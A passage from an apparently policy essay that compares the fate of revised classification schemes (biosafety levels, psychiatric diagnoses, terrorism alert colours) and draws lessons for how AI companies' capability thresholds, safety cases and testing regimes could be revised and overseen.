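| Outcome | Dropped by WHO, kept elsewhere | Kept, with the alternative in a later section | Abolished |

A planned revision date seems to matter least. The only category that had one survived intact, and the only category that disappeared everywhere did not have one. Putting a single organization in charge seems to help but is not enough, since the psychiatrists' association had full authority over its manual and still kept the old disorders.

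What outside users stood to lose from a change fits the outcomes better. Where a change threatened something they valued, such as a laboratory's permission to operate or a patient's insurance cover, the category lasted. Users of the colour scale mostly paid for it and got little back. How much the alternative required of users may matter almost as much. WHO's single diagnosis for personality disorder and the two-step terrorism alert required less than the schemes they replaced, and both were adopted. The American trait model and the case-by-case assessment of laboratory work required more, and both had trouble displacing the old categories.

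Three cases cannot prove much of this. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, and three cases cover at most three of them. The cases also differ in subject, country and decade, which the table leaves out. All three are well known because their revisions caused arguments, and historians have less to write about when a revision causes none. Other cases might make timetables look more useful.

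### Applying this to AI thresholds

A company's capability threshold looks most like the colour scale in terms of who owns it. One organisation wrote it and can rewrite it within months, as Anthropic did several times in 2026. The same company also owns much of what depends on the threshold, such as the filters, test procedures and report headings. The US state laws on safety frameworks leave the thresholds to the company, which resembles what Congress did in 2007.

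The resemblance is weaker for the list of dangers than for the wording of a threshold. The EU's Code of Practice and nearly all the published frameworks cover biological weapons, and outside testers have built a business around that category. A company that wanted to drop it would have to deal with people outside its control who rely on it. If the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning sets common thresholds, those too could resemble biosafety levels, with one organisation revising the text while companies, auditors and regulators keep using the old version.

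The largest difference from the older cases is speed. WHO took 16 years to move from the third edition of its Laboratory Biosafety Manual to the fourth. In that time, safer tests replaced much of the work that the biosafety levels had been designed for. A capability test can become too easy for new AI models within a year. If a threshold is written in general terms, it can stay the same while testers replace an outdated quiz with a harder exercise. A law or industry standard that named a particular quiz would soon require companies to run a test that every new model passes. Kojima and colleagues similarly recommend putting specific laboratory precautions in guidelines or standards, which are easier to update than legislation.

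Alternatives to thresholds exist, but they are closer to the proposals in Section III of the psychiatrists' manual than to a finished replacement. Safety cases and risk reports describe the danger of a particular model in a particular setting, much as WHO now wants laboratories to assess risk case by case. They also require more judgement than tiers do, and a customer or legislator cannot compare two of them at a glance. The laboratories' experience suggests that companies may well write safety cases and still call their models High or Critical.

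Easy revision is riskier for AI thresholds than it was in most of the older cases. The psychiatrists and biosafety experts argued about how best to describe patients and germs, but an AI company that rewords a threshold may also be deciding whether it can sell its next product. Some difficulty in changing the wording therefore protects the public. Tests could be easy to replace, while companies would have to justify any change to a threshold or its consequences to an outsider who can object. Companies could also give their findings an end date, like the one on terrorism alerts. If a finding that a model is below a threshold lapsed after six months, for example, the company would have to test the model again with newer methods or stop relying on the old result.
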